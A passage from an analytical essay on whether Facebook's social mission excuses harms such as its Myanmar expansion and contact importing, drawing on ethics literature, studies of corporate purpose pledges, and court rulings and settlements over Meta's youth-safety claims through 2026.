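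Several other principles are relevant to Facebook. A company can contribute to harm by failing to act (Principle 13). It should assess the risks before it enters a market, launches a product or makes a major change, and consult the people who might be harmed, allowing for differences of language (Principle 18). If it is contributing to harm, it should stop and use its influence to reduce any remaining harm (Principle 19). Ruggie made clear that the principles create no new obligations in international law, so a company can fall short of them without breaking any law.

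The rule against offsetting is less helpful when rights conflict. Deleting a post restricts free expression, but leaving it up may endanger somebody's life. The rule also cannot mean that a company must prevent all harm. Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, compares platforms to parking garages. A company that refuses to light its garage is complicit in the crimes that follow. But if it had to guarantee that no crime would happen there, it would have to close, and the public would have nowhere to park. Howard concludes that a company's duty is to take reasonable steps, and that what is reasonable depends partly on what the public would lose.

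The value of connecting people can justify the harm that remains after a company has taken reasonable precautions, but it cannot excuse the company from taking them.

### The reply that users do the harm

Facebook's executives have also argued that the harm is mostly not theirs to justify. Axios' *Facebook exec blames society for COVID misinformation* (2021) summarised Bosworth's position as the view that misinformation is a problem of society, not one that social networks have magnified. According to Hendrix's transcript, when Ina Fried asked him about people who refused the Covid vaccine, he replied, "You have an issue with those people", and then, "You can't put that on me". When she objected that Facebook was giving false claims enormous reach, he called this "a demand problem".

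Clegg made the point more gently in the essay that SmartCompany republished, describing ranking as "a dynamic partnership between people and algorithms". He argued that users shape their feeds by choosing friends, pages and groups. By calling ranking a partnership, Clegg conceded more than Bosworth did, because partners normally share responsibility for what they do together.

The argument draws on the sound idea that people who unknowingly help someone do wrong are usually not to blame if that person freely chose to do it. Howard gives the example of a taxi driver who takes a passenger to a nightclub, where the passenger kills someone in a fight. The driver is innocent because he could not have known. But an arms dealer who sells weapons to a tyrant is complicit in the killings that follow, even if he does not share the tyrant's aims, because he knows or should know what the tyrant will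 do. By this reasoning, Facebook is complicit in its users' wrongs if it could foresee them and did not take reasonable steps against them.

American law instead bases a company's immunity on who wrote the content, so the company can keep it even if it knew that harm would follow. *Section 230* (2025) explains this rule in its history of the statute, which defeated the Rohingya refugees' claims.

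How much a platform must do depends on its part in the harm. Anyone who can prevent a serious harm without an unreasonable burden should do so, so Howard thinks a platform must at least remove dangerous posts when someone reports them. He thinks it must also look for such posts, because it provides the place where people publish them. Its responsibility increases again if its algorithm shows a post to people who neither follow the author nor searched for the post, which he compares to selling a terrorist a larger weapon.

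Lazar makes a more sweeping argument. In a city, people can do most things unless the law forbids them, but on a platform they can do only what the designers have made possible. Designers who learn of a harmful use and leave it available therefore contribute to it as well as allow it. He concludes that they cannot disown the results by pointing to users' free choices, and that they implicitly endorse what users do. The claim about endorsement seems too strong. A company may know that some criminals use its encrypted messages and still have good reasons to offer encryption to everyone else. Howard's argument is more convincing because it requires only that the company contributed to a harm it could foresee and reasonably prevent.

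Blaming individuals is also unhelpful when no individual does much harm. In Lazar's *Lecture II* (2024), a person trapped in a tank will drown if it holds more than 700 litres. A thousand people each have a button that adds one litre, and they each get a reward for pressing it. If they all press, the person drowns. Similarly, a thousand people online may each like a cruel post without much thought, and its target will see widespread contempt. Lazar holds the platform responsible for combining these small acts into a serious harm.

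Some critics go further and call Meta a co-creator of the hatred on its services. *Attributing Responsibility to Big Tech for Mass Atrocity* (2024) bases this charge on Meta's business model, which it describes as capturing attention by manipulating users and rewarding those who manipulate others. Ranking does seem to influence what people write, since political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had become more negative in response to it. But Myanmar's army had its own reasons for spreading hatred, and would presumably have used any medium with a large audience. Howard himself doubts that manipulation is the central problem. In *The Ethics of Amplification* (2025), a talk on how algorithms promote content, he also rejected explanations based on wasted time and on the injustice of commercial surveillance. The charge of complicity is easier to prove than that of co-creation, and it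 is serious enough.

Bosworth's argument is strongest when adults knowingly risk harming only themselves, for example by staying up late to watch videos. It is weaker when the users are children or when somebody has misled them. Refusing a vaccine is an intermediate case, because an unvaccinated person may infect others. The argument offers almost no answer to people harmed by other users. Those users may be fully to blame, but the company can be too.

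### Friedman's view of what a company owes

The economist Milton Friedman would have rejected the mission-driven defence for a different reason. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he argued that executives work for a company's owners, who generally want as much profit as possible within the law and "ethical custom". An executive who spends more than the law requires on reducing pollution, at the expense of profit, is therefore spending other people's money. Friedman compared this to imposing a tax and deciding how to use the proceeds, which he considered a job for elected governments. He added that executives are experts in running their companies but have no special knowledge of how to solve social problems.

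If Friedman is right, critics should not complain that Facebook has failed to bring the world closer together, because it never owed anyone that, but Facebook also cannot use the mission to excuse harm. Friedman also thought companies often use talk of social responsibility as a "cloak" for things they do out of self-interest. Importing contacts brings in users who see advertisements, so it would have made commercial sense without any mission.

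Milton Friedman accepted that a company's owners may choose an aim other than profit. Zuckerberg controls Facebook and told investors about its social mission before they could buy shares on the stock market, so they can hardly complain that he misled them about his priorities. But their agreement covers only their own money and does not allow the company to impose risks on people who own no shares.

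Friedman's conditions also rule out some growth work. He required companies to compete "without deception or fraud", so a deliberately misleading contact screen would be wrong even if profitable. He also described an ideal market in which nobody is coerced and everyone who takes part benefits, but people harmed by what others post on Facebook may not have taken part.

Friedman relied on governments to regulate harms of this kind, which is reasonable where a government is willing and able to protect people. In Myanmar the government's own army was attacking people, so waiting for the government to regulate Facebook would have been absurd. Ruggie anticipated such cases by making a company's responsibility independent of whether the state meets its obligations. Friedman's objection to executives who pursue social goals with other people's money is much more persuasive when the money goes to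 charity than when it pays for precautions against harm the company helps to cause.

### Three decisions compared

The table applies the four standards to three of Facebook's decisions. The verdicts on importing contacts concern people who had not agreed to share their details.

| Standard | Importing contacts | 2018 ranking change | Expansion in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total good and harm | Unproven: a clearer request might have kept most of the benefit | Launch defensible; delay in correcting it probably wrong | Wrong without more reviewers, who would have cost little |
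| Double effect | Doubtful: using these people's details was the means | Launch probably acceptable; later reluctance to give up engagement wrong | Wrong: harm unintended, but Facebook did too little to reduce it |
| Consent and fairness | Wrong: they had not agreed | Mixed: users could leave, but the effects reached other people | Wrong: many victims had little or no share in the benefit |
| UN Guiding Principles | Probably wrong: good done elsewhere does not offset a breach of privacy | Unclear at launch; later a duty to act on evidence of harm to rights | Wrong: precautions were inadequate, and the 2018 assessment came after the violence |

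The standards agree most clearly that Facebook should not have expanded in Myanmar with so few precautions, though they do not imply that it should have stayed out of the country. More reviewers who spoke Burmese could have made the expansion acceptable under most of the standards. Fairness would have remained a problem, because the Rohingya would still have faced some risk, though a smaller one, for other people's benefit.

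Importing contacts did far less harm to each person, but it is still hard to defend, because Facebook could have matched only the numbers of people who had agreed to be found. If the company could show that limiting matches in this way would have produced hardly any connections, the practice might pass the test of weighing total good against total harm, though not the test of consent.

The ranking change is the easiest of the three to defend. Zuckerberg had a plausible reason to think it would help people, and one employee's warning was not strong evidence to the contrary. But evidence against the new scoring then accumulated, so Facebook's case for keeping it weakened each year, even though the company's aim had not changed.

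## Whether declared purpose predicts how companies behave

When Zuckerberg replied to Frances Haugen in 2021, he argued partly from character: he knew of no technology company that set out to make people angry or depressed. An argument of this kind treats a company's purpose as evidence about its conduct. Whether it is good evidence is a factual question, and researchers have studied it in companies of many kinds. They have to keep three claims apart, because each needs different support:

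- Companies that declare a social purpose already behave better than others. If so, researchers should find that these companies did less harm than similar companies even before the declaration.
- Companies improve after they declare a purpose. If so, their records should improve by more than those of similar companies over the same years.
- A company's purpose predicts which harms it overlooks. If so, companies with different purposes should neglect different harms, and each should be slowest to deal with the harms that its own purpose tends to produce.

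Companies can improve after signing a pledge without the pledge being the cause. Suppose 60 per cent of signatories broke labour law in the year before the pledge and 50 per cent in the year after, while the share among similar companies that did not sign fell from 40 to 30 per cent. The signatories improved only as much as the other companies, so the pledge probably did not cause the improvement, and their record was worse in both years.

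### The Business Roundtable's pledge

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, held from 1997 that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. On 19 August 2019 it published a new statement of purpose, in which 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to all stakeholders, including customers, employees, suppliers and communities. Because so many companies signed the same text on the same day, researchers could compare them with companies that did not sign.

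Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, made this comparison using 141 publicly traded signatories and 3,961 other publicly traded companies. They gave more weight to the companies that most resembled the signatories, so that the two groups matched on average in market value, profitability, growth, debt and several other characteristics. They based their main measure of conduct on Violation Tracker, a database of penalties above $5,000 imposed by more than 50 federal agencies, and used data from 2018 and 2020, the year before and the year after the pledge.

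In a given year, a signatory was 21.2 percentage points more likely than a matched company to have a violation on record. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. About 54 per cent of the whole weighted sample had some violation in a given year, so the 21.2-point gap implies that roughly 65 per cent of signatories did, against 44 per cent of their peers. None of these gaps narrowed after the pledge. Signatories also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. There was some evidence that their total emissions fell, but their emissions per dollar did not improve relative to other companies.

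These results count against the claims that such companies already behave better and that they improve. They are weaker evidence that signatories behave worse, because Violation Tracker includes only the offences that agencies caught, and inspectors may visit prominent companies more often. Many of the offences were also minor, with a median fine of under $10,000 for workplace safety violations. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no difference between the groups in more serious matters, such as large settlements over wages or discrimination, or sanctions for misleading investors. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, but the results were similar when they compared 2017 and 2018 with 2020 and 2021. They acknowledge that signatories might still improve later.

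Another test of the pledge is whether companies changed their own rules to fit it. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, read more than 600 documents from 136 listed signatories. In the sixteen months after the pledge, almost a hundred of these companies updated their governance guidelines, which set out how directors should make decisions. They generally added nothing that improved the position of stakeholders, and most kept a commitment to put shareholders first. Shareholders at 27 companies proposed ways to carry out the pledge, and all 27 companies opposed the proposals. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the statement was "mostly for show".

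The Roundtable rejected this reasoning. Its spokeswoman told Colvin (2021, *America's top CEOs didn't live up to their promises*) that the pledge expressed a belief that companies cannot prosper in the long run without investing in their stakeholders. She said this was consistent with existing law and required no change to bylaws or guidelines. Some signatories said they already did what the pledge described. Citigroup said the pledge "memorializes the Company's current practices and policies", and BlackRock said it needed no changes to its governance.

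This is a fair objection to using documents as evidence, since a company can treat its workers well under bylaws that never mention them. But a company that says it had no need to change because it already behaved well is making a claim about its conduct, which Raghunandan and Rajgopal tested and did not find to be true. According to earlier work by Bebchuk and Tallarita that Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite, chief executives almost never asked their boards for approval before signing the pledge, which suggests that many did not regard it as a change of strategy.

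By contrast, *When Corporate Purpose Fails* (Loza Adaui and Mion, 2025) found better behaviour among companies that had signed the same pledge. It examined how 928 large American companies responded to the early months of the pandemic, and checked them against a list of 210 signatories. After adjustment for finances and for ratings of social and environmental performance, signatories were more likely than other companies to adopt measures that helped their communities and other stakeholders. This is better evidence of generosity than of care in avoiding harm. It and the findings on violations could both be true, because a company can give generously in an emergency and still underpay its staff. Donations are also more visible than compliance with safety rules.

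### Goals announced after trouble

In *What Purpose Do Corporations Purport?*, Rajan, Ramella and Zingales (2023) used language-processing software to find the goals stated in the annual shareholder letters of the 150 largest American companies from 1955 to 2020. They counted thirteen recurring goals, including profit, innovation, customer service, ethics and the environment. The share of letters that stated any goal rose from a third in 1955 to all of them in 2020, when the average letter had about seven.

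Companies often announced a goal after failing at it. Those with low profits were more likely to say they would maximise shareholder value, and those with heavy debts were more likely to promise to manage risk. Companies that had been in trouble with the Environmental Protection Agency were more likely to state an environmental goal the following year. This result was statistically clear on two of the three measures used. In 2000, while Coca-Cola was settling a discrimination lawsuit, it told shareholders that it would strive to create the world's most diverse workforce.

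A company that announces a goal after a failure may be promising to do better or trying to deflect attention. Rajan and colleagues think the second explanation fits seven companies that distributed or made opioids, including McKesson, Walmart and Johnson & Johnson. After 2015, when public concern about opioid deaths grew sharply, these companies became more likely to state eight of the thirteen goals, among them ethics, customers and the environment. An environmental goal has little to do with painkillers, so deflection is more plausible than if the companies had only promised to sell drugs more carefully. But seven companies are a small sample, and the timing of an announcement is not enough to establish the motive for it.

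Companies' later actions are better evidence. Rajan and colleagues compared stated goals with detailed ratings from Sustainalytics, a firm that scores companies on social and environmental performance. They separated measures of process, such as having a programme to increase diversity, from measures of outcome, such as environmental fines.

| Goal stated in the letter | Process measures that were significantly better | Outcome measures that were significantly better |
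|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 12 of 37 | 3 of 14 |
| Social | 14 of 41 | 0 of 13 |

A few measures were significantly worse: two environmental processes, two environmental outcomes, one social process and two social outcomes. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, chance alone would make about one process measure in each row look better, so the companies that stated these goals did have more programmes. The evidence that the programmes worked is much weaker, though Rajan and colleagues note that better outcomes take time and that companies with a poor record have more to improve. They also stress that their results are correlations.

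Declaring a financial goal was no more informative than declaring a social one. Companies that announced the goal of maximising shareholder value had no better returns, profits or dividends over the next five years than companies that did not. This makes it harder to attribute the weak results for social goals to executives being insincere only about those goals.

### Evidence that purpose matters

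The studies most favourable to corporate purpose measure employees' beliefs rather than public declarations. Raghunandan and Rajgopal summarise a study in which Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019) measured purpose by how strongly employees agreed with four statements, such as that their work was "not just a job" and that they felt good about how the company contributed to the community. Companies whose employees agreed more strongly later had better operating results and share returns. Gartenberg and Serafeim then found that these beliefs were weaker in listed companies. By contrast, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) found no association between the values that companies advertised on their websites and the companies' market value.

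Together these results suggest that a purpose can influence a company if its staff believe in it, and that publishing one is poor evidence that they do. A survey of executives by Graham and co-authors (2022), also described by Raghunandan and Rajgopal, supports this. Executives reported more productivity, innovation and ethical behaviour where daily habits matched the company's stated values. But they were judging their own companies. The other two studies measured financial success, not conduct towards outsiders, so a cigarette company with a devoted workforce and a rising share price would score highly on both measures used by Gartenberg and her co-authors. Employees may also be proud of a company because it is doing well.

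Two studies do connect a company's words with its effect on others. Chava, Du and Malakar (2021) found that companies that discussed environmental topics in calls with investors later released fewer toxic substances. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that this result differs from theirs partly because executives on these calls are often answering analysts' questions, which leaves less room for self-promotion. *Sustainability‐Oriented Purpose* used a structured reading of purpose statements from 333 European manufacturers and found that companies whose statements put more emphasis on sustainability had better sustainability and economic performance.

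The European result is a counterexample to the view that purpose statements are always empty. Its subject is also more definite than the Roundtable's promise to serve everyone, since a factory's use of energy or water can be measured. But an association between statements and performance does not show which came first. A manufacturer that has already cut its emissions has more reason to put sustainability in its purpose statement, so the study fits the claim that such companies were already behaving better at least as well as the claim that they improved after adopting the statement.

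### How far the findings apply to Facebook

Facebook's mission differs from the Roundtable's pledge in ways that affect how this evidence applies to it. *Purpose in the For-Profit Firm*, a review of management research by George, Haas and colleagues (2021), distinguishes goal-based from duty-based purposes. A goal-based purpose is particular to one company and describes what it is trying to achieve, often including its products and markets. A duty-based purpose rests on wider moral obligations, such as those to workers or the natural world. The Roundtable's pledge is clearly duty-based. Facebook's mission has features of both, because the company sells connection between people and its leaders have also presented this as a service to humanity.

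Each new user served both Facebook's mission and its advertising business, so it was easier for Facebook to act on its mission than for a mining company to act on a promise to protect rivers. Facebook's declared purpose plainly did predict that it would try to connect as many people as possible, and the findings on general pledges do not count against this. But its leaders also used the mission to answer questions about how the company would treat harm. The goal of connecting people does not determine how many reviewers to hire or when to give up engagement, so on these matters the mission resembles a general pledge and deserves about as much trust.

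Other differences limit the comparison. Violation Tracker records offences such as unsafe workplaces and pollution, but most of the harms critics attribute to Facebook involved no breach of the rules those agencies enforce. Most chief executives in these studies answer to shareholders who could replace them, while Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Facebook. He could put a mission ahead of profit with much less fear for his job, so his stated purpose might predict his company's behaviour better than theirs do. The pattern Rajan and colleagues found fits Facebook more closely. In 2017, after a year of complaints that it was driving people apart, the company adopted the aim of bringing the world closer together. As with Coca-Cola, the promise could still have been sincere despite its timing.

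The claim about overlooked harms is the one most specific to Facebook and the least studied. Research on the Roundtable cannot test it, because all the signatories declared the same purpose. A proper test would need companies with many different missions. For each company, researchers would list in advance the harms likely to follow if its mission succeeded, and see whether the company was slower to address those harms than others it caused.

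Zuckerberg told the Senate that Facebook's focus on the benefits of connection had led it to overlook the dangers, which suggests that its declared purpose affected its behaviour. But a simpler explanation is that companies neglect harms that are expensive to fix. Facebook's mission and revenue both depended on growth, so the two explanations usually predict the same behaviour. Myanmar is a partial exception, because hiring reviewers who spoke Burmese would have cost very little. Either enthusiasm for connection or ordinary inattention to a small, distant market could explain the failure to hire them. Facebook also neglected harms with no special link to connecting people, as its slow response to teenagers' distress and its handling of private data show.

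### Why companies declare purposes they do not follow

A declared purpose helps predict a company's behaviour only if declaring it falsely would be expensive. Suppose a pledge earns any company that signs it $10 million in goodwill, and keeping it would cost a well-run company $2 million and a badly run one $30 million. If somebody enforces the pledge, only the well-run company will sign, and outsiders can conclude that a signatory behaves well. If nobody enforces it, both companies can sign, collect the goodwill and change nothing.

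Companies seem to gain real goodwill from declaring a social purpose. *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hedblom, Hickman and List, 2019) reports a field experiment in which a company's social responsibility raised the number of job applicants by 25 per cent, about as much as a 36 per cent increase in wages. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that rating agencies gave the Roundtable's signatories higher social and environmental scores than matched companies, though their earlier work had found that such scores follow how much a company discloses, not how well it obeys the law. Bebchuk and Tallarita add that pledges may help executives resist pressure for regulation.

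Researchers use the term decoupling for a gap between what an organisation declares and what its daily practice and incentives produce. George and colleagues divide the life of a purpose into framing, formalising and realising it, and the gap can arise at either of the last two stages. A company may publish a statement but leave its rules unchanged, as Bebchuk and Tallarita found. Or it may set up programmes and targets that do not produce the declared result, which is closer to what Rajan and colleagues found. This second kind of gap can arise without anyone lying. For example, Facebook's 2018 ranking change seems to have been sincere but rewarded angry arguments.

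#### Executive pay

Pay is one reason such gaps last. Rajan and colleagues found that about 96 per cent of top executives' pay depended on the share price and other financial measures. The proportion of companies that used any non-financial measure rose from about a third in 2008 to 45 per cent in 2020, but even in those companies such measures determined only about 4 per cent of total pay. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that many signatories required directors to own shares, but none linked directors' pay to how the company treated stakeholders.

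A hypothetical executive earns $10 million, including $7 million in shares and $400,000 that depends on four non-financial targets. One of these targets, user safety, is worth $100,000. If removing a harmful feature lowered the share price by 5 per cent, she would lose $350,000 on her shares and gain at most $100,000 in bonus. Her pay therefore gives her a reason to keep the feature, though she might still remove it out of conscience or because she expects the harm to hurt the share price more in the end.

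Rajan and colleagues partly defend this arrangement. Many goals, such as looking after customers, also serve shareholders over time, so executives paid in shares may need no separate reward for them. They found that companies that stated environmental and social goals tended to pay executives for meeting them, perhaps because these goals are more likely to conflict with profit. The defence applies to harms that eventually drive customers away, but not to harms to people who are not customers, such as Rohingya villagers without a Facebook account.

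#### Moral licensing

A social purpose might also make companies behave worse. Moral licensing is the tendency to behave worse after doing, or being associated with, something good, as when someone who has given to charity feels free to be rude to a waiter. If this happens inside companies, employees who believe they are improving the world might feel free to cut corners.

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) tested the effect of a message about social responsibility by hiring more than 1,500 people for a real job. The message increased the number of workers who shirked their main task by 24 per cent. This increase is relative, so if 20 workers in 100 would have shirked without the message, about 25 did with it. In an earlier version of the paper, List and Momeni (2017) reported a 20 per cent increase among more than 3,000 workers.

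Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, doubted that this result generalises. They pointed out that in the 2017 version the effect was statistically significant only when workers read that the employer was donating to UNICEF "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Few companies describe their good works in this way, which invited workers to take credit for the donation, and there was no clear effect without those words.

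Their own experiment gave the opposite result. They hired 697 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to make five market research calls each for an eyewear company. The researchers secretly owned all the phone numbers, so they knew which calls people had made. Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a poor country for every pair it sold. Reading this reduced the number of calls they falsely reported by an average of 0.65 out of five, slightly more than signing an honour code did (0.54). The message did not reduce false claims for bonuses.

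In a separate survey, Burbano and Chiles described a similar job to about 200 full-time employees and asked how likely they would be to lie. The charitable message reduced the stated likelihood of lying among those who believed the company was doing good, and increased it among those who did not. Declaring a purpose that employees regard as fake may therefore lead to more lying than declaring none.

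Burbano and Chiles (2022) repeated the test with a larger sample in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*. They hired 3,907 people to enter information into five websites, which the researchers again owned, and offered bonuses for extra phone calls. Workers read about the employer's ethical standards, its social and environmental giving, or neither. The researchers also warned half of the groups that someone would check 5 per cent of the work.

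| What workers read | Skipped some of the work | Claimed a false bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| Ethical standards | 20.4% | 7.6% |
| Social and environmental giving | 18.8% | 8.7% |
| Warning only | 19.8% | 6.9% |
| Warning and ethical standards | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Warning and social giving | 18.5% | 6.0% |

Several of these differences are individually too small to be sure of. After adjusting for workers' characteristics, Burbano and Chiles found that each message about values reduced skipped work by about three percentage points and reduced false bonus claims. Among workers who had received the warning, the messages had very little further effect, especially on false bonus claims. The researchers suspect the warning undermined trust, since 72 per cent of those who received it agreed that the employer trusted its workers, compared with 78 per cent of the others.

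On balance, it seems that particular wording can produce moral licensing, but that having a purpose does not usually do so. All these experiments also concern temporary workers who cheat their employer. An executive who approves a vague contact screen is helping the employer at the expense of outsiders, and shared values might encourage that kind of misconduct even while they discourage cheating the employer. This research is therefore not enough to diagnose moral licensing at Facebook or to rule it out.

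### What could make a purpose binding

Steller and Schwitteck (2026) argue in *Purpose that binds?* that a company's purpose becomes credible only when keeping to it costs money. They borrow Immanuel Kant's distinction between a commitment that holds only as long as it serves some other goal and one that holds regardless. In good times, companies with either kind behave alike, so outsiders cannot tell which kind a company has. Their example of the first kind is Unilever, which retreated from its emphasis on purpose after its chief executive remarked that some products, such as mayonnaise, don't need one. They illustrate their argument with cases but do not test how often any safeguard works.

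Changing what executives are paid for is the most direct remedy, but companies have hardly tried it. The weak results so far come from putting 4 per cent of pay at stake, so they are little guide to what 40 per cent would do. But larger rewards would give executives more reason to choose measures that are easy to improve. Rajan and colleagues note that companies may avoid paying for non-financial results because they are hard to measure. A bonus tied to Facebook's score of meaningful interactions would have rewarded executives for the angry comments that inflated the score.

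A company's legal form is harder to reverse than a bonus plan. France's loi PACTE lets a company write a social mission into its legal structure, and the food company Danone did so. In 2021, after weak financial results and pressure from activist investors, Danone's board removed its chief executive, Emmanuel Faber. Danone legally remained a mission company, but its priorities shifted. Steller and Schwitteck conclude that the legal form alone did not bind the company. The case supports that conclusion, but a board may dismiss an unsuccessful chief executive without abandoning the mission, and one case cannot show how the law has affected other companies.

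Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, went further in 2022 by changing its ownership. Its voting shares went to a trust created to protect its purpose, and the other shares went to the Holdfast Collective, so that future managers cannot simply sell the company or drop its mission. This is a much stronger commitment than a statement, because the previous owners gave up something valuable and cannot easily take it back. The change has secured the mission against a takeover, but it does not show whether Patagonia treats suppliers or the environment better as a result.

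An outside audit could help if the auditors measure results and the company cannot choose what they see. Social and environmental ratings are a discouraging precedent, because the Roundtable's signatories earned credit in them for disclosure while federal agencies were penalising the signatories more often than their peers. Steller and Schwitteck suggest that certification under a new international standard, ISO 37011, could provide a foundation, but they give no evidence that it changes conduct. The warning in Burbano and Chiles's experiment reduced false bonus claims from 10.7 to 6.9 per cent, even though workers could see that much of their work would be hard to check. That is some reason to expect inspection to work on companies too, though companies have lawyers and can negotiate over what inspectors examine.

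The Roundtable's pledge also offers a small test of whether risk deters insincere companies from declaring a purpose. Raghunandan and Rajgopal reasoned that the original 181 signatories took a risk because they could not know how investors and the public would react, while the 59 companies that joined later could see that signing was safe. If the risk had deterred insincere companies, the original signatories should have behaved better than the later ones. Instead, the original signatories had worse records than their peers, while the later signatories did not differ from their own peers, although only 40 of them had enough data to study. The risk of embarrassment was therefore too small to separate sincere companies from the others. Share prices barely moved in the days after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the pledge to cost anything.

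All of these methods bind a company more tightly to its purpose, which is useful only if the purpose rules out the harm. A trust that protected Facebook's mission of connecting people would also have protected contact importing and rapid expansion. Steller and Schwitteck more usefully suggest that a company should name in advance what it will not do, whatever the financial consequences. For example, Facebook could have promised not to promote its service in a country until it had enough reviewers who could read the main languages. Journalists and local groups could have checked whether it kept that promise. In Myanmar, keeping it would have meant either hiring more people or growing more slowly.

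## What courts make of a company's stated purpose

A company may be liable for breaking a public promise, but only if the promise was specific enough. American courts call a statement puffery if it is too vague or promotional for anyone reasonably to rely on. A café can legally advertise the best coffee in town even if its coffee is poor, but it cannot sell ordinary coffee as decaffeinated. Facebook's mission to bring the world closer together is much more like the claim to have the best coffee.

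A company's mission rarely excuses harm in court. In a deception case, a good purpose doesn't settle the usual questions, which are whether a statement was misleading, whether it mattered to consumers and, in some states, whether the speaker knew it was false. Courts deciding whether a business practice is unfair may weigh its benefits against its harm, but the company then has to show that the benefits exist, not just that it hoped for them.

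### Where judges have drawn the line

In October 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Meta's request to dismiss the states' claims that it had deceived the public about young people's safety. Meta had argued that its statements about safety and well-being were puffery or opinion. She explained that a deceptive statement normally has to be "specific and measurable", so that someone could prove it true or false. She cited a lawsuit over stolen data at Yahoo. Yahoo's claim that protecting users' information was "paramount" was puffery, but customers could reasonably rely on its statement that its safeguards complied with federal regulations.

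A vague statement can still be deceptive if the speaker knows facts that contradict it, or if it contributes to a misleading overall impression. Gonzalez Rogers therefore declined to judge Meta's statements one by one and let the states' claims proceed.

Two weeks earlier, another judge of the same court had ruled on 60 statements in *Ohio Public Employees Retirement System v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a case in which pension funds accused Meta of misleading investors. The judge dismissed as puffery the claim that Meta was taking "significant steps" against misinformation, but treated two other claims as factual because they were verifiable: that Facebook does not amplify ideas its users disagree with, and that social media does not always cause polarisation.

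The pension funds lost on both of these claims anyway. On amplification, they relied on internal reports from 2017 to 2019, which could not show that a statement made in 2021 was false at the time, and they had not identified who wrote the reports. On polarisation, their complaint contained no facts to show that Meta's statements were false or misleading. Investors who allege fraud must give more detail at the start of a case than consumers must, so this dismissal is not evidence that the statements about polarisation were true. The judge did let a narrower claim go ahead. It concerned Meta's suggestion that a programme shielding prominent users from its normal rules applied only in limited, newsworthy cases, although at least 5.8 million users were on the list by 2020.

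| Statement | How the judge treated it |
|---|---|
| Instagram is a "safe and supportive community" | Hardly specific or measurable by itself |
| Meta does more on safety than anyone else in the industry | Too vague |
| Instagram's negative effect on teenagers is "quite small" | Possibly deceptive, given what Meta's researchers had allegedly found |
| Hiding like counts had a "neutral" result | Close to a direct misrepresentation, if the test had reduced harm as the states alleged |
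| Facebook does not amplify ideas that users disagree with | Factual, but the investors had not shown it was false |

The third example is a closer call than it looks. The states cited research that allegedly found Meta's services had a "slightly negative" average effect on users, and a slightly negative effect is arguably also quite small. Gonzalez Rogers decided only that she could not reject the claim without examining the evidence more fully.

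In an earlier ruling, *Klein v. Facebook, Inc* (2022), the judge found Facebook's statement that keeping the global community safe was "an important part of our mission" too vague to be actionable. Judge Breyer similarly called many of the assurances about children's safety in Meta's 2024 proxy statement to shareholders "aspirational", and later dismissed a shareholder's lawsuit over them, as Stempel (2024) reported in *Meta Platforms defeats shareholder lawsuit over child safety claims*.

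These rulings give companies a reason to stay vague. A company that says it cares about safety takes almost no legal risk, while one that promises to answer every report of a threat within 24 hours could be sued if it takes 30. That risk also makes the specific promise more believable. If Facebook had made a specific promise about reviewers before it expanded in Myanmar, a court could at least have considered whether it had kept it.

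### The youth-harm cases of 2026

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. According to The American Bazaar, the state's attorney general had alleged that Meta misled people about how safe its two main apps were and enabled the sexual exploitation of children on them.

The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a young woman's mental health by designing addictive services. She said she had become addicted to them as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* put the total damages at $6 million, of which the jury assigned 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, to Meta. The sum is trivial for Meta, but this was a bellwether trial, which helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. If a thousand other plaintiffs won as much from Meta, it would owe them $4.2 billion.

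On 9 June, the trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, as ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

A New Mexico judge then considered whether Meta was also a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably harms public health or safety. On 6 August the judge ruled that it was and ordered it to pay another $567 million to fund state programmes, according to *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (Moon, 2026). The judge also required Meta to take measures to protect its youngest users. With the jury's penalty, the case had now cost Meta $942 million. Attorney General Raúl Torrez called the judgment historic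 but complained that decades-old laws still limited his ability to protect children online, according to *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (Raw Story, 2026).

The largest youth-harm case went to trial in Oakland, California, in mid-August. Four of the 29 states that had sued Meta in federal court in 2023 were to present their claims first. On 26 August, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories. That is about 8.5 per cent of its revenue for 2025. The Associated Press listed the main changes that Meta agreed to make for young users of Facebook and Instagram:

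- a "hard cap" on daily use, and pauses during it
- no push notifications during school hours on weekdays
- stronger checks of users' ages
- controls on bullying and on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm
- better tools for parents
- limits on features that invite comparison, such as like counts

Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement with the 29 states the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. States that had sued in their own courts needed separate approval. Massachusetts was one of them, according to its attorney general's office in *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta that requires design changes*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the settlement a "weak payoff attempt", according to Eastman (2026) in *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*.

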